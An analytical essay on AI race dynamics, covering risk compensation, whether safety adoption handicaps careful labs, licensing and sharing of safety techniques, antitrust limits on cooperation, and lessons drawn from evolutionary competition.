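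These figures may understate risk compensation, because Gan's labs can't respond by cutting their own safety work. Jensen and colleagues model developers that can make such cuts. In the earlier example of two identical developers, the probability that both avoided causing a disaster was 83.9 percent. Suppose a new technique doubles the safety odds that a developer gets from any given spending. If neither developer changed its spending, that probability would rise to 91.4 percent. But solving the equations again shows each developer spending 45 percent more on performance and about a sixth less on safety. The probability then rises to only 86.9 percent, so they lose roughly 60 percent of the gain.

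The same reasoning can favour safety when a new technique improves capabilities. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that capability research can make a reasonable developer willing to give up more for safety, if each further gain in usefulness is worth less to the developer than the last.

Road safety is the classic field for measuring risk compensation. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1975 that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. That implies a loss of well over half the benefit, which is closer to the example based on Jensen and colleagues' equations than to Gan's results. Modeling Cooperation is less pessimistic about everyday safety equipment such as seat belts and bicycle helmets, saying that compensation usually reduces the benefit without eliminating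 it.

The evidence for a large effect is apparently especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests this is because ordinary drivers gain only a few minutes by driving recklessly, whereas a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. If racing drivers hold back only because they fear crashing, a safer car lets them speed up.

If concern about safety is holding developers back, an AI race resembles NASCAR more than commuting. This was easy to doubt until recently, but Anthropic has said it will postpone its next training run for longer if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety, so a better technique could bring that run forward. The model might still be safer than one trained on the original schedule. Road accidents are a poor guide to the exact size of the effect, because a reckless driver risks his own life, while most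 of the people an AI disaster would harm have no say in how fast developers go.

### When only careful labs adopt the technique

So far, every developer has had access to the same improvement and used it. A different argument says that voluntary safety research makes the race more dangerous by handing the lead to reckless labs. It has four premises:

1. Labs with more capable AI improve faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own systems for research.
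2. Labs with higher safety standards develop capabilities more slowly.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe than cautious ones.
4. Unless governments intervene, cautious labs adopt more new safety techniques than reckless labs do.

The second and fourth premises imply that each new technique slows cautious labs more than reckless ones, and the first implies that the resulting gap grows. It then follows from the third that the leading lab is more dangerous than it would have been if nobody had invented the technique.

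That conclusion is about who leads, but total risk also depends on how risky each lab's system is. Suppose a cautious lab and a reckless lab each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the cautious lab wins, the risk of disaster is 10 percent, and if the reckless lab wins, it is 40 percent, so the total risk is 25 percent. Now suppose a technique halves the cautious lab's risk to 5 percent. If adopting it lowers that lab's chance of winning to 45 percent, the total risk falls to about 24 percent. If adopting it lowers that chance to 40 percent, the total risk rises to 26 percent.

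More generally, let q be the cautious lab's chance of winning, r its risk, R its rival's risk, d the cut in its own risk and c the drop in its chance of winning. Adoption raises total risk if

$$c > \frac{qd}{R-r+d}$$

In the example, the limit is about 7 percentage points. If the cautious lab's system had a 2 percent risk and the technique halved it, the limit would be 1.3 points. If the technique halved a 30 percent risk, the limit would be 30 points. The argument is therefore most plausible for the last few refinements at a lab that is already far safer than its rivals, and least plausible for a technique that removes a large danger.

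There is a further difficulty. The cautious lab's own chance of winning without a disaster is q(1 − r), and adoption raises that chance only if

$$c < \frac{qd}{1-r+d}$$

Since R can't be greater than 1, this second limit is never higher than the first. In the original example, the second limit is 2.6 points and the first is 7. So whenever adoption would raise the total risk, it would also lower the cautious lab's own chance of winning safely. A lab that understood this would refuse to adopt the technique, whether it cared about profit, the world's safety or both. The argument therefore works only if the cautious lab misjudges how far adoption will set it back, or adopts the technique for another reason, such as pressure from its staff. A misjudgement is quite possible if the first premise is true, because a small initial loss could grow later.

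### Testing the premises

The premise that safety slows development is often an assumption rather than a finding. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which careful developers pay an extra cost and move at speed 1, while careless ones move faster. It uses a model because there was too little data on real races. Tan notes that major AI companies have closed safety teams, and treats this as evidence that they are minimising the alignment tax to go faster. The closures suggest that managers expected to gain something, but don't show how much speed, if any, the companies gained.

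The loss of speed also depends on where a lab gets the computing power for safety. Taking it from capability research slows development, but taking it from serving customers doesn't necessarily. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares the two in a model of a single frontier. At the allocation it examines, a unit of safety work cuts 25 percent more hazard if the computing power comes from research, because slower research leaves more time to learn. A lab that takes it from customers therefore keeps four-fifths of the benefit without slowing its research, though it may fall behind later if it earns less and can't buy as many chips.

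Some safety techniques reduce a lab's chance of winning much more than others. By the earlier rough calculations, the extra computing power for Anthropic's newer weapons filter would lower an evenly matched lab's chance by about 0.2 percentage points, and a six-week delay would lower it by up to 2.6. The loss from the filter is well below even the 1.3-point limit for a lab that is already very safe. The loss from the delay could exceed that limit but is below the 7-point limit in the main example. The second premise is therefore much stronger for pauses and long periods of testing than for safety techniques in general.

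Past adoption only partly supports the fourth premise. All the leading developers adopted training on human feedback, but Google adopted text watermarks while OpenAI held back. Such decisions depend on more than how much usefulness a technique sacrifices. Redwood Research cautions that this loss is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but may not account for most of its feasibility. A technique that sacrifices little usefulness can therefore still spread unevenly, though it would do less to change who leads than one that sacrifices more.

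The argument also assumes that labs are permanently cautious or reckless. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, winners and losers chose the unsafe option at correlated rates, and the correlation was stronger when the maximum risk was higher. Players tended to copy a rival's last move, so part of their recklessness came from their rivals' behavior. If labs behave the same way, a cautious lab that falls behind may lower its standards, which would make the outcome worse than the argument suggests. But a cautious lab's example may also make its rivals more careful.

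As for the first premise, leads in AI have so far lasted months, and labs with quite different attitudes to safety have remained close in capability. This could change as AI systems do more of the research.

Finally, the argument is weaker if labs that lose the race can also cause disasters. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone almost certainly loses the prize, but its restraint still makes everyone safer. However, all labs in the model are equally dangerous at a given speed, so it leaves out the risk the argument is about, which is that a reckless lab wins.

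### Ways to avoid penalising careful labs

A safety technique with a negative alignment tax improves a system's performance as well as its safety, so even reckless labs should want to adopt it. Some customers may also pay for reliability. A hospital that can't tolerate errors could prefer a cautious lab's slower, safer system, and its payments would help that lab buy more computing power.

But commercial success brings back risk compensation in another form. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the harm to customers as the amount sold multiplied by the harm per unit. Safety work lowers the harm per unit but can raise sales, and which effect is larger depends on costs. If a technique makes each use 25 percent less harmful, total harm still rises if use increases by more than a third. A company can also expand use by allowing its system in more settings. In an example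 from Jensen and colleagues, the maker of a self-driving car must decide whether to enable the self-driving mode only on highways or on city streets as well.

A rule requiring every lab to adopt the technique prevents reckless labs from gaining by refusing it. This is the clearest reply to the argument about uneven adoption, and it depends on safety research, since a government can't usefully require a technique nobody has invented. But the rule does not stop labs from speeding up together, as the results for a 25 percent safety share show. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord sets out internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and does not limit speed.

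Safety research can also reduce risk by improving people's judgement of the danger. In a reply to *Notes on risk compensation*, one reader argues that much technical safety work helps developers reach a shared understanding of the danger. This matters because the developer that most underestimates the danger is the one likely to go ahead. Suppose five labs estimate the risk of deploying a system at 5, 15, 20, 25 and 35 percent, and each will deploy if its own estimate is below 10 percent. The first lab deploys, even though the average estimate is 20 percent. If better tests bring all five estimates to between 15 and 25 percent, none of the labs deploys.

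## When developers share a technique with rivals

A developer that invents a technique can keep it, sell it or give it away. Sharing it usually reduces the developer's lead over its rivals. In return, the developer may receive a licence fee, or face less danger from its rivals' systems if the technique makes them safer.

The two equal labs again compete for a prize of 100 and face a 20 percent risk of disaster. A has a safety technique that would cut the risk by 4 percentage points if B used it. If the technique doesn't change B's speed, sharing it raises A's expected payoff from 40 to 42, so A should give it away. If it also makes B more competitive, A should still give it away as long as A's chance of winning falls by less than about 2.4 percentage points. If it would lower B's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, as in the original example, B would refuse it, but A could profitably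 pay B to use it, since A would gain 6.2 and B would lose only 2.2.

A selfish developer is therefore most willing to share the safety techniques its rivals least want. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, explains labs' openness about safety by treating safety and performance research as separate. Labs can publish tests for dangerous behaviour, or methods of tracing AI-made content, while keeping performance research to themselves. But some research serves both purposes, as RLHF did. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) therefore lists advancing a rival's capabilities among the risks of joint safety research, along with exposing sensitive information and giving the rival opportunities to do harm.

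### Selling a technique to a competitor

In the earlier Cournot market, a technique saved A 10 per unit and could save B 4. Sharing it for free would cut A's profit from 711 to 642, a loss of 69, and raise B's by 96. Any fixed fee between 69 and 96 would therefore leave both better off. With a fee of 80, A gains 11, B gains 16, and customers pay slightly less. If A's loss had equalled B's gain, as claimed in step 4 of the four-step argument, no fee could have benefited both.

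A would earn even more by charging a royalty on each unit B sells. A royalty of just under 4 takes nearly all of B's saving, so B produces about as much as before and A keeps its lead in the market. A then earns about 778, compared with at most 738 from a fixed fee. Customers gain almost nothing, because the price barely changes.

Sometimes no licence fee for a very large improvement would be acceptable to both developers. Suppose a technique cuts unit costs from 55 to 10. If A keeps it, B can't sell anything at a profit, and A earns 2,025 as a monopolist. If both have it, each earns 900. Licensing would therefore reduce A's profit by 1,125 before the fee, but B could pay at most 900. We should expect developers to license modest improvements and keep the ones that might decide the race. They can also sell the use of a technique without explaining it, as AI companies do when they charge customers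 to send requests to a model whose design is secret.

### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, labs have a reason to publish capability research because doing so can slow the race. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, a takeoff with three racing labs would last 69 months, as it does under the common rule, instead of 18.

The result follows from comparing what one lab gives up by doing less research. As before, a lab with its own private frontier loses 2.75 percent of its payoff by delaying a month, and removes only a third of the hazard that a month's delay by everyone would remove. When all three work from one shared frontier, the same cut in research delays everybody by about a third of a month. The lab still removes a third of the hazard, but now it loses only a third of a month's discounting, and its chance of winning the prize stays at one third. The thirds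 cancel:

$$\frac{V}{3} \geq \frac{r}{3} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V \geq r$$

V is the hazard that a month's delay by everyone removes, and r is the monthly discount rate. This is exactly the condition for accepting a delay under the common rule. Publication therefore lowers the risk by more than ending the contest alone would. Gan calculates that if the labs kept separate frontiers but the prize no longer depended on speed, they would take 55 months, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. With a shared frontier, the chance falls to 6 percent.

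Bostrom, by contrast, worries that openness helps laggards catch up, and the effect could be serious. By a rough calculation with Gan's equations, the takeoff would shrink from 18 months to about 12 and a half if none of the three labs cut back and pooling their findings let them progress as fast as one lab with three times the research computing power.

The two views differ on whether labs expect everything they discover later to become public as well. If they do, research no longer gives any lab a lead, and on Gan's view labs cut back until the shared frontier moves at the coordinated pace, however much pooling helps. If a lab publishes one finding but keeps the next secret, laggards benefit and every lab still has a reason to race. Almost all real releases are of this second kind. DeepSeek's publication of its reasoning methods drew more Chinese companies into building open models, as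 we would expect on Bostrom's view.

Gan gives three reasons why real publication falls short of the ideal:

- **Delay.** A lab that publishes three months late has a head start for those three months, which brings back part of the contest.
- **Private research.** Findings that a lab keeps outside the shared frontier again give it an advantage over the others.
- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach labs in other countries, which Gan's model leaves out. Limiting publication to domestic labs would require some way to keep foreigners from reading it.

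The second limit looks the hardest to overcome. Under Gan's formula, a lab that secretly reached the goal in 18 months while its two rivals took 69 months would win the prize 96 percent of the time. The slower and safer the agreed pace, the more a lab can gain by hiding its work. Monitoring how much computing power labs devote to safety wouldn't solve this, because labs could still keep their capability findings secret.

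Gan's payoff also leaves out money from customers. A published improvement can still make every lab's product more useful, which would keep labs doing research even if none could get ahead. At the coordinated pace, labs would use only 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research, which is hard to imagine from companies whose customers expect better models every few months.

### Revealing who is ahead

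Publishing a technique also shows rivals how advanced its inventor is. In Armstrong's model, this kind of knowledge can be dangerous because teams that learn they are nearly level cut corners to win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) finds that the danger depends on how decisive a small lead is.

One paper compares races in which two developers know nothing about capabilities, know only their own, or know both. Developers that learn they are close compete harder and spend less on safety, while those that learn they are far apart relax, because cutting corners on safety is unlikely to change who wins.

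In Armstrong's model, the developer with even the slightest lead is certain to win, so the first effect dominates. When luck plays a larger part, only developers that are very close to each other still gain much from cutting corners, and making capabilities public is often safer than keeping them private. The outcome is far less certain in Gan's main scenario, where a lab with a full year's lead over a single rival wins only 71 percent of the time.

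Emery and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's system accounts for more of the total risk. Losers tend to be less capable and cut more corners, and each developer can rely on the other's safety work instead of doing its own. This finding strengthens the case for giving safety techniques to laggards. If only the winner could cause a disaster, a leader would have little reason to care about a distant rival's safety.

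### Sharing in return for leaving the race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), another preliminary paper, considers a leader that requires the laggard to give up the race in return for sharing. In its model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI, and any new discovery may be the breakthrough that wins. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Each unit of knowledge has a fixed value, which goes entirely to one state if only that state has the knowledge and is split equally if both have it.

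Sharing a unit is therefore zero-sum on its own, since the laggard gains the half of the unit's value that the leader loses. The bargain can still help both because the laggard stops its own research. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a period of research costs the laggard 1 and causes an expected 0.25 of accident damage to each state, so stopping it saves the two states a combined 1.5 per period.

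The bargain works as follows:

1. The laggard does no research.
2. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery that it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both go back to racing for good.

The size of the gap determines whether both sides will accept the bargain. In the same example, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is two behind, both accept. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to keep sharing.

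The bargain can also fail because too little is at stake. If the loser's payoff falls by only 1 per period, the laggard would accept however far behind it was, but the leader would never share. The value of everyday advances in AI matters too. If it is low, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without any bargain, and if it is too high, there is no gap at which both sides would agree to one.

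The leader could pay the laggard to stay out instead of sharing technology, but after one large payment the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can fail too, because the laggard falls further behind while it isn't researching, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this starts racing earlier, and the agreement breaks down. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. Stafford and Trager find that technology works where money fails when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. In other cases, only money works.

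Secrecy makes the bargain harder but not always impossible. A laggard that researches in secret still pays for the research and risks an accident that would expose it, so cheating may not be worthwhile if the breakthrough is distant. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers. This agreement may collapse even if neither side cheats, because an unlucky leader can run out of discoveries to share and appear to be cheating.

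Their historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts banned only the spread of weapons. States without nuclear weapons objected, and the final text promised them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

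It is unclear how much the exchange contributed. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The United States also shared nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty, which weakened the incentive to join. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because inspectors can tell a power station from a bomb factory more easily than they could tell research for a better office assistant from research that leads to a superhuman system.

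### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for the American weapons held by NATO commands in Europe. They are close to a pure safety technique, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, and an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. By the two-lab arithmetic, the United States should have been glad to give them to every nuclear power.

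The United States was more willing to share the idea of locks on nuclear weapons than their design. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. But according to a 1999 Carnegie Endowment commentary, Washington had shared its secrets about nuclear safety technology only with its closest European allies, because it feared that helping new nuclear powers would undermine the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

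That fear is about the hazard effect rather than the gap effect. Locks make each weapon safer, but giving American help to countries that defy the treaty may tempt others to defy it. Counting accidents alone, a lock that halved the risk in each nuclear state would raise the total risk only if it more than doubled the number of such states. That seems unlikely, but the calculation leaves out deliberate war, which was probably the larger concern. The Carnegie Endowment commentary disagrees with withholding help and criticises Washington for not extending its own prudence to emerging nuclear powers, where a political crisis might end in a catastrophic accident.

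The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a different explanation, based on the technology itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his 2024 study, which compares US efforts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including efforts that failed. Ding argues that complex technologies require close technical cooperation and a lot of trust between states, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A state can recommend coded locks for weapons in a speech, but to help a rival build one into its warhead, engineers have to discuss how the warhead works. The rival may also suspect that the lock contains a hidden way to disable the weapon.

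Ding's cases include some cooperation with Moscow, so the claim that Washington helped only close allies is too strong unless it refers to detailed designs. Together, the two accounts suggest that a state may withhold a safety technique even when it fears no loss of military advantage, because sharing it could affect third parties or expose other secrets. The two-lab arithmetic leaves out both of these effects.

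*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* draws lessons from this case for proposals such as "Permissive Action Links for AI". Some AI safety techniques are as easy to share as McNaughton's idea. For example, Anthropic's paper on two-stage weapons filters explains the method without revealing how to train Claude. Helping a rival check its unreleased model for hidden misbehaviour is more like working on its warhead, because the helper would need access to something the rival keeps secret.

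### What AI developers share

The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members in late 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about the risks of advanced AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

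According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum says this sharing has helped members improve their safeguards. It plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because the Forum has published few details about how the sharing works or how much each company contributes.

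Jailbreaks are a natural thing for developers to share first, because warning rivals about one reveals little about how a company trains its models and may bring a warning in return. Information about dangerous capabilities is more sensitive, since it can show rivals how far ahead a company is. In Emery and colleagues' terms, revealing that lead could encourage companies to take more risks in a close race and fewer in an uneven one.

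Members may also use the Forum to protect their lead over companies outside it. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation. If the report is right, the sharing leaves the gaps between the three roughly unchanged and slows the companies behind them.

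In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, each using its own safety evaluations. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that they tested only publicly available models. Testing before release could prevent more harm, but it would let a competitor see an unreleased product and would require the kind of trust that Ding describes.

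### Competition law

Companies that cooperate on safety must also consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. US courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their purpose, including those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it.

Felstead thinks courts would probably allow most safety cooperation, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports. But companies can't be sure, because the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and even favorable guidance would not stop a private company from suing. Sharing information about release dates or prices is especially risky because it could help competitors collude.

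An agreement to pause carries more antitrust risk. If several labs promise one another to stop training whenever a model fails a safety test, a court might treat the promise as an illegal restriction of output. Felstead describes three ways to reduce the risk. Each lab could pause on its own, but then its rivals would not be committed to pausing. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, which gives the labs a better legal argument but may still look like coordination. Or a law could require the pause, and complying with it would not violate antitrust law.

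Congress has made exceptions to antitrust law before. A 1993 law requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit the damages they might owe. The law doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests adding a narrow exception for safety pauses. A 2015 law exempts companies that exchange information about cyberattacks, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging information about the risks of frontier AI.

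Stafford and Trager's bargain would face the greatest legal obstacles if companies tried it, because the leader would be giving a competitor technology in return for not competing. OpenAI's charter contains a reversed version, in which OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead notes that stopping alone could count as OpenAI's own decision, but that assisting the other project would probably require an agreement, which might be an illegal restriction of output.

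## What biological competition does and does not show

Natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring than others. An improvement common to all of them may leave each one's share of the population unchanged, as in step 3 of the four-step argument, but it can still increase the number of organisms.

### Relative and absolute fitness

An organism's absolute fitness is the number of offspring it leaves. Its relative fitness is that number compared with the average for its population. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two types, and the first type leaves an average of 1.2 offspring each and the second 1.0 before the parents die. The table shows this case and what happens if richer food multiplies both numbers by 1.5 or a disease halves them.

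| Offspring per member | First type's new share | Change in the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 54.5% | +10% |
| 1.8 and 1.5 | 54.5% | +65% |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 54.5% | −45% |

If p is the first type's share and the two types leave w₁ and w₂ offspring, the new share is

$$p' = \frac{w_1 p}{w_1 p + w_2 (1-p)}$$

The four-step argument is correct about shares. Any factor that multiplies both w₁ and w₂ cancels, as in the ratio form of a contest, so help that multiplies both types' offspring equally leaves their shares unchanged. When the shares do change, the first type gains exactly the 4.5 percentage points that the second loses.

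It is wrong about population size. In the first row, the second type loses share but not members, because each parent still replaces itself. If the disease in the last row persists for ten generations, a population of 1,000 shrinks to three or four, even though the first type's expected share rises to 86 percent.

### Antlers and eyesight

Frank thinks competition in nature sometimes benefits the whole species and sometimes harms it. Sharper eyesight helped the first hawk that had it to catch more prey, and as the trait spread, hawks became more effective as a species. A bull elk's antlers, which can weigh more than forty pounds, help him win fights over mates but slow him down when wolves chase him into dense woods. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win and all of them would escape more easily. In a 2009 column in the Taipei Times, Frank compares the antlers to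 the complex securities that investment managers create to beat one another's returns. When all of them do this, nobody gains an edge and a financial crisis becomes more likely.

John Whitfield, reviewing Frank's book *The Darwin Economy* in Slate, rejects the distinction because "All evolution is positional." He disputes another of Frank's examples, the speed of gazelles. When one gazelle became faster, cheetahs ate the slower ones, and then the cheetahs became faster too. Collins, in *Whitfield on the Darwin Economy*, adds that a useful gene spreads because the lines of animals without it die out, not because it improves those animals. The species ends up consisting of the descendants of one lucky individual.

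Whitfield is right about which traits spread. But he also says cheetahs and gazelles would all be better off if they had stayed slow, because running fast uses energy they could spend on offspring, and legs built for speed break more easily. If so, the race made both sides worse off, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. Collins points out that the size of an advantage matters as well as rank. In a drought, for example, an animal with far more food than its neighbour is much more likely to survive. If two animals have nearly the same amount, survival may depend on luck.

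The geneticist Bruce Wallace's distinction between hard and soft selection helps to settle the disagreement. Under hard selection, an organism survives if it meets a fixed standard, however many others also meet it, as in an exam with a pass mark. Under soft selection, a fixed number of places go to the best competitors, as when people apply for a single job.

Suppose sharp-eyed hawks raise 1.2 chicks for every 1.0 that other hawks raise. With plenty of prey and nesting sites, selection is hard, and once every hawk has sharp eyes, the population grows by 20 percent a generation. If the valley has room for only 100 hawks, selection is soft. The trait spreads at the same rate, from half the population to 99 percent in 26 generations, but the population stays at 100. Frank's example therefore works only if better eyesight relieves whatever was limiting the number of hawks, which we can't infer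 from the spread of the trait.

Antlers are subject to both kinds of selection. Fights over mates are soft selection, because the number of females is fixed, while escaping from wolves is closer to hard selection. Suppose evenly matched bulls split the matings equally, but a bull with large antlers wins 60 percent against a small-antlered rival. Suppose also that large antlers lower his chance of surviving wolves from 90 percent to 80. If a bull's score is his share of matings times his chance of survival, large antlers raise it from 45 to 48 percent when his rival's antlers are small. When both bulls have large antlers, each scores 40 percent. The herd may not shrink, since a few bulls can mate with all the females, so the loss falls mainly on the competitors.

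AI developers also face both kinds of selection. A hospital that will buy any system above a certain accuracy applies hard selection, and a customer who wants only the best model applies soft selection. A technique that improves every developer's accuracy can create new sales to hospitals without changing whose model the other customer buys.

### The Red Queen and a fixed supply of energy

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, in most groups of organisms he examined, a species that had existed for a long time was as likely to die out as a new one. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, explains that the number of surviving species then decays exponentially:

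$$N(t) = N_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

If the extinction rate is 0.1 per million years, half the species disappear in about 7 million years, however old they are. This is puzzling if adaptation makes species better at surviving. Van Valen proposed that a species' rivals, predators and parasites keep adapting too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

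Van Valen, in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980), based the hypothesis on a fixed supply of energy. Sunlight that one plant in a forest absorbs is not available to any other, and an animal's food can be eaten only once. He measured a species' absolute fitness by roughly how much of this energy it controls. If E is each species' energy, his claim is that

$$\Delta E_1 + \Delta E_2 + \dots + \Delta E_n = 0$$

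This goes further than Whitfield's claim. Shares always add up to 100 percent, but changes in energy add up to zero only if the total supply is constant. Even then, one species' gain need not be any particular rival's loss. If foxes gain 5 units of energy, rabbits might lose 8 and plants gain 3.

Van Valen called the constraint a realistic idealisation and listed exceptions, including mass extinctions and the first occupation of a habitat. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, consider the assumption false. Phosphate, a nutrient that limits life in the sea, became nearly seven times as concentrated over the past 540 million years. Living things caused part of the growth in resources. Plants and fungi released minerals by breaking down rock, and burrowing animals brought buried nutrients back to the surface, where other species could use them. Even competing species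 could therefore improve at the same time.

Vermeij and Roopnarine also question whether species usually keep one another evolving. In a simple model of three species, each species pushes a trait of each of the others either up or down, which gives 64 possible arrangements. Only three arrangements keep all three traits changing in one direction. They infer that fewer than 5 percent of three-species interactions should fit the Red Queen hypothesis, but this assumes all 64 arrangements are about equally common in nature.

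Solé is much more favourable to the hypothesis and cites experiments on viruses and on water fleas and their parasites. Those experiments are good evidence that species adapt to one another, but they don't show that the total supply of resources is fixed. Both sides could be right, since two species can keep adapting to each other while the resources available to them grow.

For AI developers, the size of the market corresponds to the energy supply in Van Valen's argument. His zero-sum accounting fits developers that compete for the same customers. His exception for newly occupied habitats fits better when a technique makes AI useful for a new kind of work.

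### Unequal stakes

Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), propose the life-dinner principle as one reason a side might have an advantage in an evolutionary arms race. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. Selection should therefore act more strongly on rabbits, and their defences should improve faster than foxes' methods of attack. The payoffs are far from zero-sum, because a caught rabbit loses all its future offspring, which is much more than the fox gains from one meal.

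But selection depends on how often the animals meet as well as on what each stands to lose. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (2024) contrasts the life-dinner principle with the rare-enemy principle, which holds that selection to resist an enemy is weak if few animals ever meet it. Suppose being slow raises a rabbit's risk of death in a chase by 10 percentage points, but only one rabbit in a hundred ever meets a fox. Slowness then reduces rabbits' fitness by 0.1 percent on average. A fox hunts nearly every day, so if a slow fox gets a tenth fewer meals and raises 5 percent fewer cubs, selection for speed is fifty times stronger on foxes than on rabbits.

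Unequal stakes also affect competition between developers, and can do so immediately rather than over generations. In the simple ratio-form contest, a developer that values the prize at 200 spends twice as much as one that values it at 100, and wins two-thirds of the time. A start-up that sells only AI may therefore try harder than a conglomerate that could survive on its other products. Unlike the rabbit, however, the start-up needs investors to fund its extra effort, and the conglomerate may have far more money.

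### Selection among firms

In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian made the classic case for applying natural selection to firms. He argued that managers facing an uncertain future can't know which choice will maximise profit, but that the market still keeps the firms that make a profit and eliminates those that make losses, whatever their managers intended. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago by randomly chosen roads, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer can predict which road will still have travellers on it without knowing how they chose.

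Edith Penrose, another economist, objected in 1952 that the analogy leaves out human decisions. Organisms compete because they produce more young than their environment can support, but firms don't reproduce, so something else has to explain why people start and expand them. The obvious explanation is the desire for profit, which Alchian had hoped to do without. Penrose also thought that treating innovations as chance mutations left them unexplained, and that firms often change their environment instead of merely adapting to it. Alchian replied that he had used biology only to illustrate his theory, which did not depend on it.

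Penrose's objection seems especially strong for AI. A developer can lose money for years if investors expect it to win later, so the market may be slow to remove firms that make bad choices. AI also has very few leading developers, and selection is unreliable in small groups. In the Moran process, a standard model of a constant-size population, a new type with a 20 percent advantage takes over a population of six about 25 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a type with no advantage. In a population of 1,000, the figures are 17 percent and 0.1 percent. The success of one AI company over five others is therefore weak evidence that its approach to safety, or to anything else, was better.

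There is some evidence that organisations follow a Red Queen pattern. In a 1996 study that Solé lists among the work Van Valen inspired, William Barnett and Morten Hansen examined retail banks in Illinois. They theorised that a bank under pressure from a rival looks for ways to improve, and its improvement then puts pressure on the rival. They found that banks with recent experience of competition were less likely to fail, while experience from the distant past made failure more likely, presumably because old lessons no longer applied.

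If the theory is right, rivals can make one another stronger in absolute terms, even as each makes it harder for the others to succeed. The evidence from banks is difficult to interpret, because competition also eliminates weak banks, and the survivors might have been stronger from the start. For AI, the theory suggests that experience of competing makes a developer better at whatever the competition rewards, which may not include safety.

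### How developers differ from organisms

Perhaps the most important difference is that AI developers can survive by copying a rival's technique. An animal cannot acquire a rival's genes, so a better gene usually spreads as the animals that carry it replace those that lack it. A technique can also succeed without its inventor winning. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

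Whitfield's argument that all evolution is positional assumes that organisms without an improvement lose out to those with it. Bacteria are a partial exception. They can pass genes directly to one another, including genes for antibiotic resistance, so a threatened strain can survive by acquiring a neighbour's defence. Alchian also allowed for copying, and treated imitation by firms as the counterpart of heredity.

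Developers can also look ahead. Van Valen stresses that nothing in evolution chooses its strategy, and that a species may never reach the best design if it would have to pass through a worse one first. A developer can accept a year of poor results to switch to a better design. Some organisms seem to anticipate events. Trees, for example, drop their leaves before winter because past winters killed trees that didn't. Selection can't prepare a species in this way for a disaster that has never happened.

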